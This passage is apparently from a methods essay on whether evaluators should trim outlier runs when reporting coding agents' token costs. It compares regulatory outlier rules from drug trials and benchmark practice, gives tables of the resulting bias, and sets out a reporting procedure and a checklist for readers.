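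Trimming can also remove faults that leave no error in the records, such as the wrongly formatted password in Alier Forment and colleagues' experiment. And some questions don't involve long runs. For example, a developer deciding whether to wait while the agent fixes a bug wants to know how long a typical run takes.

These are good reasons to examine long runs, but weaker reasons to delete them. The median already describes a typical run, with less bias than the 50% filter. An evaluator who suspects an unrecorded fault can read the log. If loops are rare, ten runs are too few to estimate how often they happen, and readers can see that uncertainty in a wide confidence interval but not in a trimmed mean.

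### Who pays for the long runs

The main objection to trimming is that long runs are usually the agent's own work, and someone pays for them. If a task's token use is lognormal, with a median of 2 million and a log-spread of 0.30, runs above the 50% filter's upper limit make up 9% of runs but use 15% of the tokens. A company that uses the filtered mean to budget for 1,000 runs will be about 120 million tokens short.

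Long runs also show developers what to fix, such as the repeated views and edits that Bai and colleagues found. An evaluator who trims those runs cannot measure whether a fix worked.

Trimming is therefore easiest to defend as a second analysis beside the full one. Several other fields have reached a similar position.

### What drug regulators allow

A company that tests its own drug has an interest in which patients count, so regulators have written rules about leaving patients out. The international guideline ICH E9, which the US regulator, the FDA, published in 1998, calls the statistical definition of an outlier "to some extent, arbitrary" and says an outlier is most convincing when there is a medical reason as well as a statistical one. Any outlier rule in the trial's plan must not favour one treatment in advance. If the plan has no rule, the researchers should analyse the actual values,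 repeat the analysis with the outliers removed or reduced, and discuss the difference.

Trivedi and Schmitt do not say when they chose their filter, and published only the filtered analysis. The filter is not among the seven limitations their paper discusses. The 50% rule applies the same limits to both sides of a pair, but an evaluator who expects one condition to prevent runaway runs cannot call the rule neutral in advance.

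ICH E9 also recommends comparing the results for all patients with the results for those who followed the protocol. Confidence in the trial increases when the two sets of results agree, but having to exclude a substantial share of patients casts doubt on the trial.

Bioequivalence studies are a closer match to agent evaluations. They test whether two versions of a medicine deliver the same amount of drug into the blood, often with few participants (the minimum is 12), and they compare geometric means. The ICH, the international body that harmonises drug rules, acknowledges in its guideline M13A (2024) that one extreme value can have a large effect on such a small study. It still does not let researchers remove a value solely because a statistical test identifies it as extreme. They may remove data for protocol breaches documented at the time, and they must submit all the data with the extreme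 values flagged.

EMA's *ICH M13A Guideline on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives examples of such breaches. A participant may not finish the pre-dose meal, or may vomit soon after the dose. The protocol should list these reasons for exclusion in advance, and the researchers should generally document each exclusion before the laboratory measures the blood samples. The equivalent for agents is to decide which runs to exclude before anyone sees the token totals.

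Under M13A, a company also cannot give the drug to some participants again and use the new results to justify removing the extreme ones. The same reasoning applies to agents, because if a run used three times the median, a second attempt will almost certainly use less, whether or not anything went wrong the first time.

The guideline makes one exception, for participants with almost no drug in their blood (less than 5% of the geometric mean), who probably never swallowed the dose. The ICH accepts this exclusion only in exceptional cases, and generally for no more than one participant per study. A run that uses a twentieth of the usual tokens is similar, since the agent probably never started work. At a log-spread of 0.30, ordinary variation would practically never produce such a run.

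Canada used to allow more. Under Health Canada's *Conduct & Analysis of Comparative Bioavailability Studies* (2023), researchers could remove up to 5% of participants as outliers, or one participant in a study of 20 or fewer. The outlier had to lie outside the range of all the other observations, and researchers had to apply the rule whether or not the drug passed without it. This cap would have allowed 33 exclusions in Trivedi and Schmitt's study, either as 5% of the 660 runs or as one for each task's 20 runs, but they dropped about 64.

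Even that allowance no longer applies to most tablets and capsules. According to Health Canada's *Notice to stakeholders* (2025), M13A replaced the outlier section for studies in submissions filed after 27 December 2025.

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated researchers who took four common liberties with their analysis, such as choosing between two outcome measures, and found that the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 61%. They proposed that authors who eliminate observations also report the results with them included. This is close to ICH E9's requirement, and evaluators of agents can meet it with almost no extra work because they already have the data.

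### Trimming in computer benchmarks

The best precedent for trimming is MLPerf Training, which measures how long a computer system takes to train a model to a set quality. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the organisers discard the lowest and highest results and average the rest. Even then, results are uncertain by very roughly 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for others.

The rule suits this benchmark because every run has to reach the same quality target, so training times can vary while the final quality stays the same (*MLPerf Training Benchmark*, 2019). The organisers also decide in advance to drop only the fastest and slowest runs. In its slides, MLPerf (2020) tells participants to submit the logs of all their runs, so other people can inspect the discarded ones.

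Dropping two results can still remove a large share of the data. Dell Technologies, which sells computers for this kind of work, lists minimum run counts of 3 for a large language model, 5 for image classification, 10 for speech recognition and 40 for medical image segmentation. Dropping two runs would remove 67% of the large language model runs, leaving only the median, 40% of the image classification runs, 20% of the speech recognition runs and 5% of the medical image segmentation runs.

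This matters more when the results are more skewed. If training times had a log-spread of 0.10, the median would be 0.5% below the mean. At 0.30, which is typical of coding agents, it would be 4.4% below. Also, some agent runs solve the task and others fail. MLPerf's example therefore supports using a fixed rule, trimming both ends equally, and publishing the logs, but it does not show that an evaluator can safely drop an agent's long runs.

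SPEC, whose benchmarks measure processor speed, doesn't let testers pick their fastest run. Under its 2026 rules, a tester runs each program three times and the software reports the median, or runs it twice and the software reports the slower time. For an AI agent, reporting the higher token count of two runs would overstate the mean by about 17% at a log-spread of 0.30. That would make it a poor basis for a budget, but the error would not favour the tester.

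### An AI study that reports the effect of its filter

In *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported how their outlier filter affected their results. They studied how to pick the best of many answers to the same problem. Their method finds the stretches of each answer where the model was uncertain about the next token, then calculates the average position of those stretches, called the entropy centroid. It picks the answer with the lowest centroid, where the uncertainty came earliest.

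Some answers stop too soon or repeat themselves, which distorts their centroids. The researchers therefore first remove answers whose centroids are far from the average of all the candidates. This filter chooses between answers rather than averaging costs, so its effects are not evidence about the bias of a median filter, but it is a useful example of reporting.

In the paper's tests of five models on five sets of problems, the filter changed accuracy by 0 to 6.67 percentage points, with a median change of 1.1. Only 10 of the 25 changes were below 1 point, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect is negligible and below 1% for most models. The largest changes were on a mathematics contest with 30 questions, where each question is worth 3.3 points. Half of the 20 changes on the other sets were also 1 point or more.

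The method as a whole improved accuracy by 5.3 points on average, so the filter's effect is not obviously small. The table also omits the agent tasks and does not show whether each change was a gain or a loss. Readers can question the conclusion only because the researchers published the numbers, which most studies that use a filter do not include.

### A limit on the bias

No standard sets how much bias to accept, so it is a matter of judgement. One reasonable limit is that trimming should move neither mean by more than a tenth of the claimed effect, which is 0.7% for a saving of 7%. If the filter lowered only one condition's mean by this much, the reported saving would be about 6.3% or 7.7%, depending on the condition, and that difference is unlikely to change a decision.

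The formula for the filtered mean of a lognormal cell shows which rules pass:

| Runs kept | Change in mean, s = 0.30 | s = 0.50 | s = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50% of the median | −5.8% | −16.4% | −24.9% |
| Half to twice the median | −0.6% | −6.2% | −13.9% |
| A third to three times | −0.02% | −2.1% | −7.9% |
| A quarter to four times | 0.0% | −0.7% | −4.4% |

At a log-spread of 0.30, the 50% rule exceeds the limit about eight times over. Keeping runs between half and twice the median drops 2.1% of runs and barely passes. It fails once the log-spread rises above about 0.31. At 0.50, the evaluator has to keep runs from a quarter to four times the median to stay within the limit, which drops about one run in 180. At 0.66, all four rules fail.

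A larger claimed saving raises the limit on how far trimming may lower the mean. If the claimed saving were 20%, the limit would be 2%. The 50% rule would then pass at a log-spread of 0.20, where it lowers the mean by 1.3%, but would still fail at 0.30.

A trimming rule loose enough to be defensible removes very few ordinary runs, so most of the runs it removes will be ones where the agent got stuck in a loop, hit a fault or used a different strategy. An evaluator has to read the logs of those runs anyway to find out what happened, and can then exclude the faulty runs, giving the fault as the reason, and keep the rest.

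A rule that looks harmless in the table may not be, because the table assumes lognormal costs and so leaves out the occasional run in which the agent gets stuck in a loop. All four rules would remove such a run if its cost exceeded four times the median. The calculation can help an evaluator choose a rule before the experiment or judge a published result without the raw data. Once the runs are complete, the evaluator should compare the filtered and unfiltered means directly.

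### Checking several thresholds

A comparison that holds at every threshold does not depend on the filter. The next table returns to the two agents with equal medians and log-spreads of 0.30 and 0.50, where the 50% filter reversed the result:

| Runs kept | Dropped from A | Dropped from B | A's mean compared with B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0% | −7.7% |
| A quarter to four times the median | 0.0% | 0.6% | −7.1% |
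| A third to three times | 0.03% | 2.8% | −5.7% |
| Half to twice | 2.1% | 16.6% | −2.2% |
| Within 50% | 9.9% | 29.2% | +4.0% |

The difference shrinks steadily as the filter tightens, so A's advantage comes from having fewer very long runs. The evaluator should publish every row, because choosing one after seeing them all produces false positives, as in Vankov's simulations.

Excluding a few results can reverse the outcome in real data too. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) tested how feedback on their code affects coding agents. In one comparison, feedback appeared to raise average use by 43,000 tokens (95% interval 28,000 to 59,000), but that analysis included 25 results whose token counts were upper-bound estimates. Without them, feedback appeared to lower average use by 8,000 tokens (interval 1,000 to 15,000). Either analysis alone would have looked statistically significant. The researchers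 published both and called the effect uncertain.

### When one condition loses more runs

If a filter removes far more runs from one condition than from the other, the imbalance is a finding about the conditions. The condition that loses more runs may have more variable costs or cause more faults.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows how much such runs can matter. The study tested small coding agents under five conditions (F, R, C, H and T), with 924 runs in each. In H, 106 unsolved runs ended at the five-minute limit, compared with 17 to 20 in each of the other conditions. In C, the system rejected 114 runs because their prompts were too long, while no other condition had more than one such rejection.

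The researchers kept these runs and graded whatever edits the agent had made before a limit stopped it. On that basis, F solved 23.8% of its runs and H solved 21.8%. Dropping every run that lasted the full five minutes would have raised the rates to 24.3% and 24.1%, almost eliminating H's disadvantage. Dropping the rejected prompts would have raised C's rate from 24.0% to 27.4%, well above F's, although a user who chose C would still have prompts rejected.

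When prompts are rejected 114 times in one condition and almost never elsewhere, the condition is the likely cause, so an evaluator has no good grounds for excluding the rejections as technical faults.

### How to report the result

An evaluator can deal with most of these problems in five steps:

1. Write down the analysis before seeing any results. The plan should name the target quantity, the metric and limits of any filter, and whether a dropped run leaves every average or only one.
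2. Exclude runs for cause first, using the same check on every log and without looking at the token totals.
3. If the question is about cost, lead with the mean of all the remaining runs. If it is about a typical run, lead with the median.
4. Repeat the comparison at several thresholds and publish all the answers.
5. For each condition, report how many runs each rule removed, why, and how many of them had succeeded.

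The first step is practical in this field. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) tested whether a code-quality score predicts how many tokens agents use to review proposed changes. The researchers registered their plan in advance and repeated some of the reviews to separate the variation between runs from the variation between changes. A small pilot with repeated runs would give an evaluator the log-spread needed to choose a threshold.

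Evaluators who have already seen their results cannot take the first step, but they can say so and complete the other four. A report that follows the whole procedure needs only a paragraph. The figures in this one are invented:

> Agents A and B each attempted 100 tasks five times, for 1,000 runs. In an analysis plan dated before the first run, the evaluators named mean tokens per run as the main measure. They used a script to search every log for provider timeouts and host crashes, and replaced the 6 runs of A and 8 of B that it excluded. Over the 1,000 valid runs, A averaged 2.31 million tokens and B averaged 2.48 million, so A used 6.9% fewer (95% interval 1% to 12%). Keeping only runs between a third and three times their cell's median removed no runs of A and 3 of B, and reduced the difference to 5.6%. Keeping only runs between half and twice the median removed 11 runs of A, 7 of which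 had passed, and 24 of B, 15 of which had passed. This reduced the difference to 4.5%. Over all valid runs, A passed 81% and B passed 80%. B's longest runs repeated the full test suite after every edit, which accounts for part of A's advantage in tokens.

A buyer can find the average cost in the paragraph, a developer can see where the difference comes from, and a reader who prefers a filtered figure can find that too.

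### A checklist for readers

Most published results contain less detail than this. A reader can still ask:

- Does the headline number describe the average cost, a typical run or only the runs that passed a filter?
- What did the filter measure, where were its limits, and did the evaluators choose them before seeing the results?
- How many runs did each condition lose, and for what reasons?
- Do the pass rates include the dropped runs?
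- Is there an unfiltered result, and does it point the same way?
- If there isn't one, how does the claimed effect compare with the bias that the filter would cause at a plausible log-spread?
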